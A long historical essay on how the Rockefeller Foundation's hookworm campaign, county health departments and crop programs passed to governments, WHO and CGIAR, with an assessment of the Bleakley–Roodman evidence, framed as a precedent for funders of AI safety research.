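# The Rockefeller Foundation's health and crop programs, their passage to WHO and CGIAR, and what this predicts for AI safety research

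## The two programs and the pattern they are said to show

John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, set up the Rockefeller Foundation as a charity in New York in May 1913. Its purpose, quoted in SNAC's archival catalog entry *Rockefeller Foundation*, was "to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world". Over the next six decades the foundation built two large programs abroad, one to fight infectious disease and the other to breed higher-yielding wheat, maize and rice. Governments and intergovernmental bodies later paid for or copied these programs. Admirers think both followed the same method, in which a private donor proves that something can be done and public funding then takes over. Donors who pay for AI safety research have looked to this history for guidance.

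### The health program

The health work is older than the foundation. In October 1909 Rockefeller pledged $1 million over five years to the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission, which ran a campaign in eleven southern US states against hookworm, an intestinal parasite that causes anemia. The new foundation then took the campaign abroad, according to its centennial history, *Health & Well-Being* (Matysiak 2014). The Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the records, reports that the foundation created an International Health Commission on June 27, 1913, and renamed it the International Health Board in 1916 and the International Health Division (IHD) in 1927. Farley's history of the division uses the last name for the whole period from 1913 to 1951.

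The IHD was more an operating agency than a grantmaker. It sent its own doctors and engineers into the field, some of them for a whole career. Lewis Hackett, for example, joined in 1914 and worked in 17 countries over 35 years. By the time it closed, the IHD had started programs in over 80 countries and allocated over $94 million. Hookworm, tuberculosis, yellow fever and malaria accounted for 90 percent of its disease budget.

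The IHD's purpose changed over time. Wickliffe Rose, a former philosophy professor who directed it until 1922, wanted to bring existing medical knowledge to more people. Frederick Russell, director from 1923 to 1935, wanted to produce new knowledge, and under him the foundation set up laboratories in New York. Max Theiler developed a yellow fever vaccine there, and in 1936 an assistant director of the IHD became the first person to receive it, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. A government asked to take over a program knows much better what it would be paying for if the program delivers a known remedy than if it searches for a new one.

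After the Second World War, governments began to put far more money into health, and new international bodies appeared, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, in 1948. In 1951 the foundation's trustees closed the IHD as an independent agency and moved its remaining staff into a new Division of Medicine and Public Health. According to Matysiak, they did so because the foundation's resources had come to look small beside those of the new agencies, and because agriculture and the social sciences were competing for the money. Neither reason implies that the IHD had finished its work.

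### The crop program

The agricultural program began in Mexico in 1943. The foundation's scientists worked with the national government to raise harvests by breeding better varieties of wheat and maize and improving irrigation and fertilizer use. The trustees saw this as a natural extension of their interest in public health, since badly fed people fall ill more easily. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, was part of the team in Mexico.

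The program got its popular name a generation later. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Seed Money*, William Gaud, the head of the US aid agency USAID, said in 1968 that Pakistan could now feed itself in wheat and rice and that India was on its way, and he called this a "green revolution". The term now covers the new cereal varieties, the water, fertilizer and pesticide used with them, and the larger harvests that followed.

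By then the work had spread beyond Mexico, and the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations were supporting international centers, research institutes that breed crops for many countries and give the results away. LittleSis, a database of organizations, dates the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines to 1960 and the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) in Mexico to 1963. Two more centers, for tropical agriculture in Nigeria and Colombia, followed in 1967, according to the STEPS Centre. No single government was the obvious one to take over these institutes, so donors formed CGIAR, originally the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, to finance them jointly. Its sponsors were the World Bank and two United Nations bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the Development Programme. The founding resolution in CGIAR's archive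 dates from May 1971.

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Rockefeller pledges $1 million for a hookworm campaign in the American South | Matysiak |
| 1913 | New York State charters the Rockefeller Foundation, which creates its international health service in June | SNAC; Rockefeller Archive Center |
| 1914 | The health service opens its first campaign abroad, in British Guiana; the Sanitary Commission ends | Matysiak |
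| 1936 | First human test of the foundation's yellow fever vaccine | Rockefeller Archive Center |
| 1943 | The crop program starts in Mexico | Matysiak |
| 1948 | The WHO comes into being | Rockefeller Archive Center |
| 1951 | The trustees close the IHD | Matysiak |
| 1960 | IRRI opens the line of international centers | LittleSis |
| 1969 | Heads of aid agencies meet at Bellagio, Italy, to discuss crop research and its rising cost | CGIAR |
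| 1971 | Donors found CGIAR | CGIAR |

### The pattern

The idea that governments should take over was the foundation's own, and it was there early. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1917* has a section headed "Helping Governments to Assume Responsibilities". Later admirers built on it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Pioneers Public Health in Foreign Lands* describes pilot projects, followed by the training of local professionals who could carry on once the foundation had gone. For the crop half, Rural 21's *Moving towards One CGIAR* (2021) has the foundations supporting the breeding and harvests rising, but the investment falling short of what a growing population needed, so that a wider network had to form. Put together, these accounts give a sequence of six steps:

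1. Choose a problem that someone already knows how to solve, or soon could. Hookworm suited the purpose because a doctor could show the worm to a patient under a microscope and treat it with a drug. Rose thought of such a disease as an "entering wedge" for permanent health departments.
2. Run a demonstration, which is a limited program meant to show a government and its public that the problem can be solved at a bearable cost.
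3. Share that cost. The foundation negotiated agreements under which the government would gradually take on the expense.
4. Train local staff, so that the work does not depend on visiting Americans. In Mexico the crop program supported the training of a generation of agronomists.
5. Withdraw. Rose held that the foundation's aid had to be temporary.
6. Leave a public body in charge.

The second step matters most, and the IHD's malaria work in Italy is an example of it. From 1924 Hackett's team identified which local mosquitoes carried malaria, studied where they preferred to breed, and treated those places with Paris green, an arsenic compound that kills larvae. The program lasted ten years, and public health workers from many countries visited the site, according to the China Medical Board's *The History of Rockefeller Antimalaria Efforts*.

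The foundation's project in Sardinia was also called a demonstration, though it was hardly a "limited" one. It set out in 1946 to eradicate the malaria mosquito from the entire island and employed 33,000 people at its height. Matysiak reports that new malaria cases there fell from more than 75,000 in 1946 to fewer than 10 in 1951, but the native mosquito survived. The project therefore showed that malaria could be stopped, but not that the mosquito could be wiped out. A government deciding whether to copy it would need to know whether it was being offered a way to stop malaria or a way to wipe out the mosquito, and how much it would cost.

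Steps five and six are also easy to confuse. A foundation can leave without anybody taking over, or keep paying after a public body takes charge.

The sequence as a whole is also ambiguous. It can be read as a chronology, in which the foundation acted first and a government acted later, but people who cite it usually mean that the government acted *because* of the foundation's example. Testing that claim requires an estimate of what would have happened without the foundation's program. Supporters of the IHD answered that the division filled niches which governments could not or would not address, as Youde summarizes their argument in *The Rockefeller and Gates Foundations in Global Health Governance*. For the crop centers, the Rockefeller Foundation has published a similarly confident account in which the Bellagio meetings were "the catalyst" for CGIAR.

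But the Rockefeller Archive Center itself attributes the growth of government health funding, and of bodies like the WHO, to postwar concerns. If governments were going to spend more on health after 1945 anyway, the IHD may have influenced how they spent the money without causing the increase. That influence would still be a considerable achievement.

Much of this history comes from the foundation, the archive that keeps its papers, and associations that promote private giving. These organizations know the files well, and the archive's account includes campaigns that went badly. Still, admirers tend to list the programs that lasted, so their lists do not show how often such programs succeed.

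### Three things that "handed over" can mean

Even where a public body did end up in charge, "the foundation handed its program over" can describe quite different events.

In the simplest case, a state takes over a running service. Foundation staff have set up its payroll, supplies and daily routine, and on an agreed date a ministry takes responsibility for it. The same inspectors keep visiting the same houses, but the government now pays them. The Rockefeller cases to examine here are Brazil's services against yellow fever and malaria. A claim that a state took over a service is fairly easy to check, because there should be an agreement, a line in the state budget, and work still going on some years later.

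CGIAR brought in new donors to fund existing institutes. IRRI, for example, was the same institute in the same place before and after the founding resolution of 1971. The foundations also stayed involved. According to notes among CGIAR's founding documents, several participants at a meeting in April 1970 stressed that the foundations should take the lead in planning and in keeping the institutes well managed. The national aid agencies at that meeting were American, British, Canadian and Swedish. The mosquito program in Brazil had depended on persuading the government of the affected country, whereas the crop centers depended mostly on persuading the governments of rich countries to spend aid money on farms abroad. Those governments' reasons for starting or stopping may differ from those of a health ministry whose own citizens are ill.

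With the WHO, people moved to a new organization and brought their techniques and convictions with them. The foundation kept the IHD itself until closing it. Fred Soper, who had fought mosquitoes for the IHD in Brazil, left in 1947 to direct the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which soon became the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Paul Russell, an IHD malaria specialist, sat on the expert committee that prepared the WHO's malaria work. This kind of influence can be large, but it is the hardest to establish, because a new organization hires from many places and its staff might have reached the same policies without having worked for the foundation.

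Showing that each of these events happened takes different evidence, and each would satisfy a different donor. A donor who wants to stop paying needs a state or another funder to take on the cost, and former staff rising to senior posts elsewhere does not achieve this. It might be enough for a donor who mainly wants its methods to spread. The distinction also affects what counts as failure. If a ministry signs for a service and lets it collapse, the transfer happened but the program did not survive it. If an institute survives but must look for money again every few years, a transfer also happened, though perhaps without the security the original donor had in mind.

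### Why funders of AI safety research look for precedents

AI safety research is work on making advanced AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a system's internals how it arrives at its outputs) and evaluation (testing what it can do and how it behaves). Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds the field, named seven rooms in its San Francisco office after philanthropic successes, including the Green Revolution, when it was called Open Philanthropy. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a review written for the grantmaker, Muehlhauser (2017) chose historical cases partly for their resemblance to the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* lists the Green Revolution first among its examples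 of unconventional bets that succeeded, and argues that philanthropists can back unproven ideas more freely than governments, which must justify their decisions to voters. That argument concerns who can start a field, but the Rockefeller programs ran long enough to also offer some evidence on who funds one twenty years later.

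## The hookworm campaign in the American South and whether it worked

Economists have studied the effects of the 1909–1914 hookworm campaign closely, so it is a good case for checking what a Rockefeller demonstration showed.

### Why hookworm

Hookworm larvae live in warm, damp soil that contains human feces. They enter the body through bare skin, usually between the toes, and travel through the blood and lungs to the throat, where the host swallows them. In the intestine they feed on blood and lay tens of thousands of eggs, which return to the soil wherever there is no proper privy. The disease rarely kills directly, but it stunts children and leaves people exhausted.

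Charles Stiles, a zoologist in the federal public health service, spent years trying to interest officials in hookworm. He got little money and some mocking press in 1902, when a New York newspaper asked whether someone had found the "germ of laziness". In 1908 he showed his lantern slides to the president of the General Education Board, Rockefeller's fund for schools, and then to Frederick Gates, Rockefeller's closest adviser. Gates wanted to build systems instead of relieving individual cases, which he called giving "wholesale" rather than "retail". According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, fighting hookworm appealed to him as a way to start public health systems in the South.

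Hookworm also suited the purpose for practical reasons. Thymol, a cheap drug that patients took with Epsom salts, worked within 24 hours. Safe privies and shoes prevented reinfection. John Ferrell, who directed the campaign in North Carolina, pointed out that because the disease is chronic, staff could demonstrate it on any day of the year in any community. An epidemic disease such as yellow fever might be absent when the county commissioners visited.

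Rockefeller's $1 million was meant to bring doctors, health officials, churches, schools and the press together "for the cure and prevention of hookworm disease", in the gift's words, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center. The commission's full name included the word "eradication", but according to the archive, its leaders did not really intend that, because they knew the worm would return wherever precautions lapsed. They cared more about the permanent health offices.

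This is probably why the board chose Wickliffe Rose, a mild-mannered southerner, to lead the campaign and kept Stiles away from its public relations. In 1913 Stiles, still a federal employee, wrote to parents in Wilmington, North Carolina, that their children had been eating food contaminated with human feces. The parents besieged the mayor, and Stiles reported this to Rose as a success.

### What happened at a dispensary

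The commission's doctors first tried to estimate infection by looking at people, which proved unreliable. The campaign became famous for a method that came from Marion County, Mississippi, where a temporary clinic opened on December 17, 1910, and drew large crowds. Rose told the directors in the other states to copy it (Elman, Feltey and colleagues, 2024, *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South*). The clinics, called "dispensaries," generally stayed in a county for about six weeks.

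The work began with a survey. From 1911, staff examined stool samples from rural schoolchildren under the microscope and inspected the privies at homes and schools. M. H. Boerner, the doctor in charge of the Texas campaign, said infection rates among rural schoolchildren in the other ten states ranged from a few percent to about 90 percent, according to *War on the Hookworm* (1912).

People then brought stool samples to the dispensary, where a microscopist checked them for hookworm eggs while the crowd waited to look through the microscope. One Tennessee schoolteacher rode eight miles to a dispensary to fetch specimens for his pupils, and every child present that day handed in a sample. Anyone who tested positive went home the same day with thymol and instructions.

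Meanwhile, staff gave lectures with lantern slides, posters and photographs of families before and after treatment. More children than adults came, and the children told their parents about the lectures.

Getting privies built was the last and hardest step. Thymol killed the worms a patient already had but did nothing about contaminated soil, so without privies patients could be infected again. Planters and mill owners owned most of the houses where tenants and workers lived, so even families who had seen the eggs and believed the lecture often had no say in whether to build one. Taxpayers objected too. Although the campaign treated patients in front of crowds, Olin West, the Tennessee director, asked the commission not to publicize that four counties had agreed to build sanitary privies at their schools, because the news might raise a "howl".

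According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the commission often counted people as "cured" if they had received medicine, and staff rarely checked whether they had taken it. Boerner even claimed that every infected child in the ten-state surveys had received treatment. This is hard to reconcile with doctors' experience. *Hook Worm Eradication* (Sharp, 1910) describes about a dozen hookworm patients in Georgia, none of whom had come for treatment of their own accord. The dispensaries surely drew more willing patients, but the commission could still count people as cured if they never took their thymol, or if they took it and then risked reinfection by walking barefoot over the same ground a week later.

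### Which counties it reached

*Extending Public Health* (Elman, McGuire and Wittman 2014) reports that the campaign's teams found hookworm in about 40 percent of the people they surveyed. The campaign's best-known number is that 40 percent of all southerners had hookworm, but this would follow only if the surveyed places were typical of the South, and there are good reasons to doubt that they were.

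A dispensary could open only where local officials let it in and agreed to pay its local expenses. Many refused. One North Carolina county board withdrew money it had already promised, on the grounds that spending on hookworm would ruin its party. Entire states held out as well:

- Texas joined only in 1912. A Texas medical editorial, *The Hook Worm* (1911), explained that the state had no money for its required share. Its governor until 1911 had said that Texas could endure the worm better than a debt to Rockefeller.
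- Arkansas blocked state-supported work until 1913, a year before the campaign ended.
- North Carolina was more welcoming, and Ferrell's staff had worked in nearly 60 of its 100 counties before 1912.

Elman, McGuire and Wittman studied how these obstacles changed the campaign. The commission lacked the time and resources to cover every county, and it altered its operations in ways that systematically changed which kinds of counties it surveyed and treated. They conclude that this selectivity limited the campaign's ability to estimate how common hookworm was, treat it, and eradicate it. If cooperative counties differ from hostile ones in wealth or soil, an average over the cooperative ones misstates the rate for the region. The disease could also persist in counties that turned the doctors away, because infections there went untreated.

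Access was unequal within counties as well. Rose wrote that he had never visited a dispensary without seeing both Black and white patients, and Elman, Feltey and colleagues confirm that the services reached both groups. But the dispensaries worked within segregation and did not challenge the planters who controlled tenants' housing. As a result, many Black families could get the drug but not a privy.

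The commission disbanded on December 31, 1914, without having eradicated hookworm. The disease was still common in the South in the early 1930s, according to *Human Intestinal Parasite Burden and Poor Sanitation in Rural Alabama*. Mississippi's health department received its last hookworm report, of three cases, in 1992, according to *Parasitic Infection Surveillance in Mississippi Delta Children*. *The Hookworm Blues* (Sanders and Goraleski, 2017) reports that in 2017 researchers found the parasite in 34.5 percent of 55 stool samples from 24 households in rural Alabama. That sample is too small to give a rate for Alabama or the South, but it shows that hookworm is still present.

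Popular writers are less careful. Philanthropy Roundtable put the supposed elimination of hookworm in the title of its account, *Eliminating Hookworm in the U.S.* Bleakley and Wasserman wrote in a newspaper article of vanquishing the problem "for good", although they gave part of the credit to local health boards that continued the work afterwards.

### Did it raise schooling and income?

A campaign can fall short of eradication and still do a great deal of good. Bleakley (2007), in *Disease and Development*, asked whether the campaign left southerners better educated and better paid. Places with a lot of hookworm were worse off to begin with, so comparing them with healthier places at a single date would not help. Bleakley instead compared how much they changed. If deworming helps children in school, then schooling should improve most where the most children had worms. Economists call this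 design difference-in-differences. Simplified, the equation is

$$Y_{ijt} = \beta\,(H_j \times Exp_t) + \delta_j + \delta_t + \text{controls} + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the outcome for person $i$ in place $j$ at time $t$, such as whether a child is enrolled in school. $H_j$ is the place's infection rate before the campaign, and $Exp_t$ is exposure to the period after it. $\delta_j$ removes permanent differences between places, $\delta_t$ removes changes common to all of them, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is the unexplained remainder. The key number is $\beta$, the extra improvement in places that started with more hookworm.

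For schooling, Bleakley compared clusters of counties within the eleven states. $Exp_t$ switches from 0 to 1 with the 1920 census. For income, he grouped people by their state and year of birth, since many moved away as adults. Exposure in this case is the number of childhood years after 1910. It is 0 for someone born in 1891, who turned 19 as the campaign began, 1 for someone born in 1892, and 19 for anyone born in 1910 or later. The census had no question about income until 1940, so for the longest comparison, across censuses from 1870 to 1990, he used measures of how well each person's occupation typically paid.

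The campaign appeared to work. Before 1910, an area with an infection rate 10 percentage points higher had school attendance about 1 point lower. By 1920 that gap had nearly vanished. People born later in high-hookworm states also went on to hold better-paid occupations. Bleakley also checked adults, who had far fewer worms than children and so should have benefited little from the campaign, and found no robust gains among them.

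The charity evaluator GiveWell had relied partly on this study in recommending deworming programs. Its senior adviser David Roodman re-examined the evidence in *The Impacts of Hookworm Eradication in the American South* (2018) and reached a different conclusion. Bleakley told him that the original data and code were effectively lost, so Roodman's team rebuilt the dataset, collecting nearly 50 variables from century-old books and state reports. They also used newer census files, including complete records for 1910 to 1940, which made the dataset about 100 times larger than the original, according to GiveWell.

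Roodman got recognizably the same results for most of Bleakley's tables, and disagrees mainly about how to interpret them. He accepts that high-hookworm areas caught up with the rest, but finds that the catch-up in schooling began around 1880, about 30 years before the first dispensary.

If the schooling gap had shrunk by the same amount every decade from 1880 to 1930, it would have been smaller after 1910 than before, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the campaign even though the gap was closing no faster than it had been. Bleakley allowed for steady trends in some of his calculations. Roodman worries that such corrections may not remove an S-shaped trend, in which the gap closes slowly, then faster, then slowly again.

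Roodman therefore looked for a break in the trend. If the campaign caused the catch-up, progress should have sped up when the campaign began and slowed once its benefits had fully arrived. The campaign's start date is useful evidence because it was partly accidental. Rockefeller's money could have come five years earlier or later, whereas the South's long economic development was going to happen anyway. Roodman fitted one straight line to the years before the campaign, one to the years around it and one to the years after, and tested whether the slope changed where the lines met.

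The table gives p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a bend at least this large if the true trend were straight. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they take a bend seriously. Where there are two values, Roodman ran the test with and without Bleakley's full set of controls for differences in health, education, race, farming and family background.

| Outcome | Census data | Bend at the start | Bend at the end |
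|---|---|---|---|
| School enrollment | Rebuilt version of Bleakley's samples | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| School enrollment | Enlarged samples | 0.87 and 0.94 | 0.10 and 0.17 |
| Full-time school attendance | Enlarged samples | 0.43 and 0.68 | 0.06 and 0.07 |
| Occupational standing (stand-in for income) | Enlarged samples | 0.33 to 0.69 | 0.18 to 0.86 |

The bends fall at the 1910 and 1920 censuses for schooling, and at the birth years 1891 and 1910 for occupational standing. The column for the start matters most, and none of its p-values is close to 0.05. The catch-up in schooling did slow after 1920, but Roodman is a little generous in calling the slowdowns in the enlarged data "generally statistically significant", since none of the four p-values is below 0.05. In any case, the campaign should have produced a speed-up before the slowdown, and there was none.

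One result did support Bleakley. In the rebuilt version of his smaller samples, the trend in full-time school attendance changed significantly at both dates, in the directions he predicted. The change at the start disappeared in the larger samples.

### How much the reanalysis settles

A high p-value does not show that the campaign had no effect, and Roodman says the effect may have been too small to detect. He also had not registered the straight-line test in advance, which leaves more room for choosing a test that gives a particular answer. But he tried other approaches, including one in which a computer picked the two dates where each income trend bent most, and that one did not find the pattern Bleakley had proposed.

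No one can fully explain why the old and new graphs differ. In 2017 Bleakley reread his paper and listed the errors and ambiguities he had noticed in *Corrigenda for "Disease and Development"*. For instance, the long-run income analysis covered only white men, which the published article barely mentioned. Bleakley defended the choice, arguing that slavery and later integration made Black Americans' careers hard to compare across such a long period. Roodman included women and Black Americans, then reran the tests on white men alone and got the same answer.

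A deeper limitation of both studies is that they measure how much hookworm a place had before the campaign, rather than how many people the campaign treated there. Roodman accepts that the South made sharp progress against the disease in the early 1910s. But if coverage was as patchy as Elman, McGuire and Wittman suggest, the missing break could mean that the campaign cured too few children to show up in a census. That would count against the campaign but would be little evidence about deworming itself. GiveWell, which relies mainly on research from Kenya, continued to recommend deworming charities after taking Roodman's findings into account.

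The replication database FORRT lists Roodman's as the only attempt to replicate Bleakley's hookworm study and records the outcome as "failed". Roodman's test can be passed, since he came to a more favorable view of Bleakley's separate study of malaria eradication. The claim that the hookworm campaign made southerners better educated and richer could still be true, but on the evidence so far it is unproven.

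### A persuasive demonstration and a proven one

Ferrell's ten-point plan for the campaign became a model for the foundation's later health work. Its first point was "to demonstrate to the people of that state that hookworm disease is a reality". The dispensaries did this very well, because a skeptical farmer could look at the hookworm eggs himself and his neighbors could watch a sick child recover.

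That makes the campaign a persuasive demonstration, which changes what onlookers believe. A *proven* demonstration has to show that the program causes the results people claim for it. The crowd at a dispensary could see that the infection was real and that treatment helped, but not whether infection in the county would stay down once the doctors left, much less whether the children would earn more in 1940.

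The commission could have checked some of this by testing the same schoolchildren again a year or two later and comparing them with children in counties that no dispensary had visited. Instead it counted packets of thymol, which was easier and gave a more encouraging number.

Proving that the campaign worked also requires some idea of what would have happened without it, and the commission was not the only group working on southern sanitation. Members of the Tuskegee Woman's Club gave clean-up demonstrations on Alabama plantations years before Rockefeller made his gift. In Virginia, the Negro Organization Society, an alliance of Black religious and secular groups, drew 130,000 Black and white participants to a clean-up week in 1913. These groups contributed to any improvement in southern health in these years.

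The campaign did prove that a small staff could find a widespread disease and treat it in public, cheaply enough that many reluctant counties paid part of the bill. That gave counties a reasonable basis for acting, since treating an anemic child is justified without a forecast of adult earnings. It is a much weaker basis for telling later donors that Rockefeller's money eradicated hookworm or made the South richer. Gates and Rose might not have minded, because they most wanted permanent health departments that local taxpayers would fund.

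## How governments were brought to share the cost

Rose set out early how governments should come to pay for permanent health departments. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Start of Something Big* lists four principles from his years as director, which come from an unfinished history by Lewis Hackett:

- Public health work is fundamentally a job for government.
- The IHD can help government agencies organize, and can provide expert advice, money and places to train staff.
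- The IHD's aid is temporary and must end once a government can run its own public health work.
- All aid must aim to create or strengthen government health agencies.

These principles rule out a permanent Rockefeller clinic, even a good one. But they leave open who decides when a government is ready to manage alone, and a government that receives free help has little reason to declare itself ready. A declining-share contract avoids this problem by setting a timetable at the start. The foundation's share of the cost falls each year and the government's rises until the government pays everything. Birn and Richter's *U.S. Philanthrocapitalism and the Global Health Agenda*, a critical account of the Rockefeller and Gates foundations, reports that governments typically began at 20 percent of the cost and reached the full amount within a few years.

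### What a declining share buys

Suppose a hypothetical health unit costs $10,000 a year. The government pays 20 percent in the first year, then 40, 60 and 80 percent, and the whole cost from the fifth year on. The foundation pays the rest, which falls from $8,000 in the first year to $2,000 in the fourth. Over ten years, the foundation pays $20,000 and the government pays $80,000.

A finance minister might agree to this because the government gets a $10,000 service for $2,000 in the first year, and its contribution rises by only $2,000 in each of the next four years. By the time the foundation leaves, the unit has employees and patients who would object if it closed.

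The foundation could then report that each of its dollars drew four from the government. The accounts would support that claim, but they would not show what the government would have spent anyway. If the government would have opened the same unit alone in year six, it would have spent $50,000 by year ten. In that case, the foundation's money only opened the unit five years earlier, and it added $30,000 in government spending, not $80,000. The table gives other possibilities.

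| What the government would have done alone | Extra years of service | Extra government spending over ten years | Foundation's cost per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened a unit | 10 | $80,000 | $2,000 |
| Opened one in year six | 5 | $30,000 | $4,000 |
| Opened one in year three | 2 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Opened one in year one | 0 | −$20,000 | No extra service |

Getting a government to act five years sooner may be well worth $20,000, because it can prevent illness during those years. But a donor who takes credit for the whole $80,000 assumes that the government would never have acted otherwise. Governments have some reason to encourage that assumption, because they may lose the subsidy if they admit they were about to start anyway.

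These figures also assume that the government keeps paying. If it closes the unit when the foundation leaves, each side has spent $20,000 on four years of service.

### County health departments in the United States

The best-documented success was in the United States. Around 1909, at most a handful of counties had a full-time health director. By 1939 more than 1,370 did, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and the foundation had spent over $2.7 million on rural health, or about $2,000 for each of those counties. *Explaining declines in US rural mortality, 1910-1933* (Hoehn Velasco, 2016) describes the model department for a county of 25,000 people as having a doctor, a nurse, an inspector and a budget of $10,000 a year.

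Hoehn Velasco traces the first of these departments to Jefferson County, Kentucky, which paid for it with its own money. In 1911 the US Public Health Service set one up in Yakima County, Washington, to fight typhoid. Rockefeller money first went directly into county budgets in 1915. By 1931 about 600 counties had departments. Although 88 percent of these received some outside money, the counties supplied most of the funds, and Rockefeller money made up about 4 percent of the average budget.

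How much the foundation mattered depends on whether the counties would have started without its contribution. The 4 percent figure doesn't show this, because the contribution was meant to shrink and would look small in an average over many years even if it had been decisive at the start.

The Committee on Economic Security, which drew up President Roosevelt's social security plan, reported in *The Extension of Public-Health Services* that county commissioners would almost never vote the first money for a full-time health unit unless somebody outside offered to help. It explained that people can see a road or a school building, whereas a health department exists to prevent things that may happen in the future. This is good evidence that outside money led counties to set up health departments sooner, though the committee was arguing for federal grants and so had a reason to stress how reluctant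 the counties were.

Rockefeller was also not the only possible source of outside money. From 1922 to 1929, under the Sheppard-Towner Act, the federal government gave states matching grants to teach mothers about infant care (see Moehling and Thomasson 2012, *Saving Babies*). Some counties that took Rockefeller money might have found another sponsor a few years later.

Then came the Depression. By the committee's estimate, local governments cut their health budgets by an average of 20 percent after 1930. The federal count in *Extent of Rural Health Service in the United States* (1937) shows what happened to the departments:

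| End of year | Counties with full-time health service |
|---|---|
| 1932 | 581 |
| 1933 | 530 |
| 1934 | 542 |
| 1935 | 615 |
| 1936 | 946 |

The jump in 1936 followed the Social Security Act of August 1935. Its Title VI authorized $8 million a year for state and local health services, including staff training. One year's authorization was about three times what the foundation had spent on rural health by 1939.

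Edgar Sydenstricker, a statistician who worked on the plan, explained the rules in *Public Health Provisions of the Social Security Act*. The Public Health Service insisted on "new money", meaning that states and counties could not use the grants to replace what they were already spending. Part of each grant depended on a state's population. At first, a state could match half of that part with its existing health spending but had to match the other half with new spending. The amount that existing spending could match was to shrink by about 10 percent a year, so that after ten years only new spending would count, unless spending on local health services in the state had already reached an average of $1 per person.

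This arrangement made local governments pay more over time to keep the help, as Rockefeller contracts did, but unlike those contracts it set no date for the help to end.

The count of counties with a full-time director gained 331 in 1936, but 52 of these were New York counties that had belonged to health districts for years. Officials had left them out because they misunderstood the definition. Many others joined new districts in which several counties shared one director, including a Georgia district of 15 counties. The number of departments therefore grew more slowly than the number of counties with a full-time director.

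Of the 946 counties, 926 still received outside help from state boards of health, the Public Health Service or charities, including the foundation. Very few had reached the intended end of a declining-share contract, where the local government pays for everything. Instead, higher levels of government took over much of the subsidy. This still met the foundation's aim of putting a public body in charge, but it differed from the result the contract describes and depended on a national political decision during an economic crisis.

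A local start did not guarantee that county health work would last. Oklahoma had made what federal officials called a creditable beginning, but a new administration suspended all of it. Service returned to one county in 1934, and 17 more joined in 1936, once federal money was available.

In 1939 the Surgeon General gave the foundation part of the credit for keeping local departments going "on a scale sufficient to prove its value". The foundation printed this in a confidential bulletin for its trustees, so it was not an independent assessment. But he headed the Public Health Service, which now distributed the federal grants, so his view of what had justified them deserves some weight.

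### Whether the departments saved lives

Economists can test the effects of the county health departments more directly than those of the hookworm campaign, because records show which counties had a department and when it opened. Like Bleakley, Hoehn Velasco made a before-and-after comparison, using death rates in counties with and without a department and allowing for trends within each state.

The published version of the study, Hoehn-Velasco (2018), finds that a county health department prevented about two infant deaths per 1,000 births, and about three in purely rural counties. The departments did little for the health of the population as a whole. Rural infant mortality fell from 88 per 1,000 births in 1917 to 62 in 1934, but the departments account for only 8 to 10 percent of the decline over the study period.

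The benefits differed by race. The 2016 version of the study had separate figures by race for about a quarter of the sample. In those data, health departments prevented about eight deaths per 1,000 births among Black infants, whose death rate was nearly twice that of white infants. The effect for white infants disappeared once Hoehn Velasco accounted for state trends.

She also found that infant deaths fell more where a larger share of the budget came from Rockefeller or from funds for mothers and babies, while a larger share from the states or the Public Health Service made no clear difference. Funders chose where to work, and a county that attracted Rockefeller money may have had problems that were easier to fix, so these results can't be read as a ranking of funders.

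### British Guiana and Madras

The foundation took the same principles abroad with less success. Rose approached the British Colonial Office in 1913 and quickly arranged a hookworm campaign in British Guiana. The foundation agreed to pay for surveys, treatment and public education, and trusted the colony to pay for privies and a permanent health service. Colonial officials thought the foundation had unlimited wealth and should pay for everything, including prevention. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the two sides argued constantly over what the foundation would fund, but it also calls the campaign a success.

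Part of the trouble was probably how the foundation and the colony divided the costs. In the invented example, both sides pay for the same unit, so neither can have its part without the other's. In British Guiana they divided the work by task. The foundation treated people, which was quick and made them feel better, while the colony had to build privies, which was slow and would bring it little gratitude. Officials could accept the treatment and put off the building, and people would then catch hookworm again.

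The foundation began intensive hookworm work in Madras, in southern India, in 1922. There were more infected people than the staff could handle. Much of the population moved around, poverty and caste made it hard to build privies, and the provincial government would not fund sanitation. The campaign was over by 1928. More people knew about hookworm, but the disease persisted and the foundation had not obtained the local money it wanted.

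After Madras, the IHD decided to run hookworm campaigns only where latrines already existed. Treatment was more likely to last in those places, but the IHD gave up the harder aim of getting latrines built. A high success rate there would be weak evidence of whether a demonstration can persuade an unwilling government.

American counties were richer than Madras, and the model department required them to pay a few salaries, while Madras faced the cost of privies for an entire population. From 1935 the counties also had federal funding. A declining-share contract can make a cost easier to accept by spreading it out, but the government must still be able to afford the final amount.

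### Training people to take over

A government that agrees to pay for a health service still has to find people to run it. This was a problem even in the United States, where Sydenstricker expected services to spread only as fast as states could find trained staff. The federal rules therefore set aside 12.5 percent of the grant money for training, and states did not have to match that share.

The foundation had been working on the shortage for two decades. According to Birn and Richter, the IHD founded 25 schools of public health and paid for 2,500 health professionals to do graduate study, mostly in the United States. Batista (2023) recounts in *Limits of the Rockefeller Foundation fellowship funding* that the schools that received its money included Johns Hopkins and Harvard, and others in London, Toronto, Warsaw, Zagreb, São Paulo and Calcutta.

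The IHD's 2,500 fellowships averaged about 25 for each of the almost 100 countries and colonies where it worked. That many fellows might fill the senior posts in a small health ministry, but they could not staff clinics across a country. The foundation wanted fellows to go home and teach others, so where they ended up mattered more than how many it trained directly.

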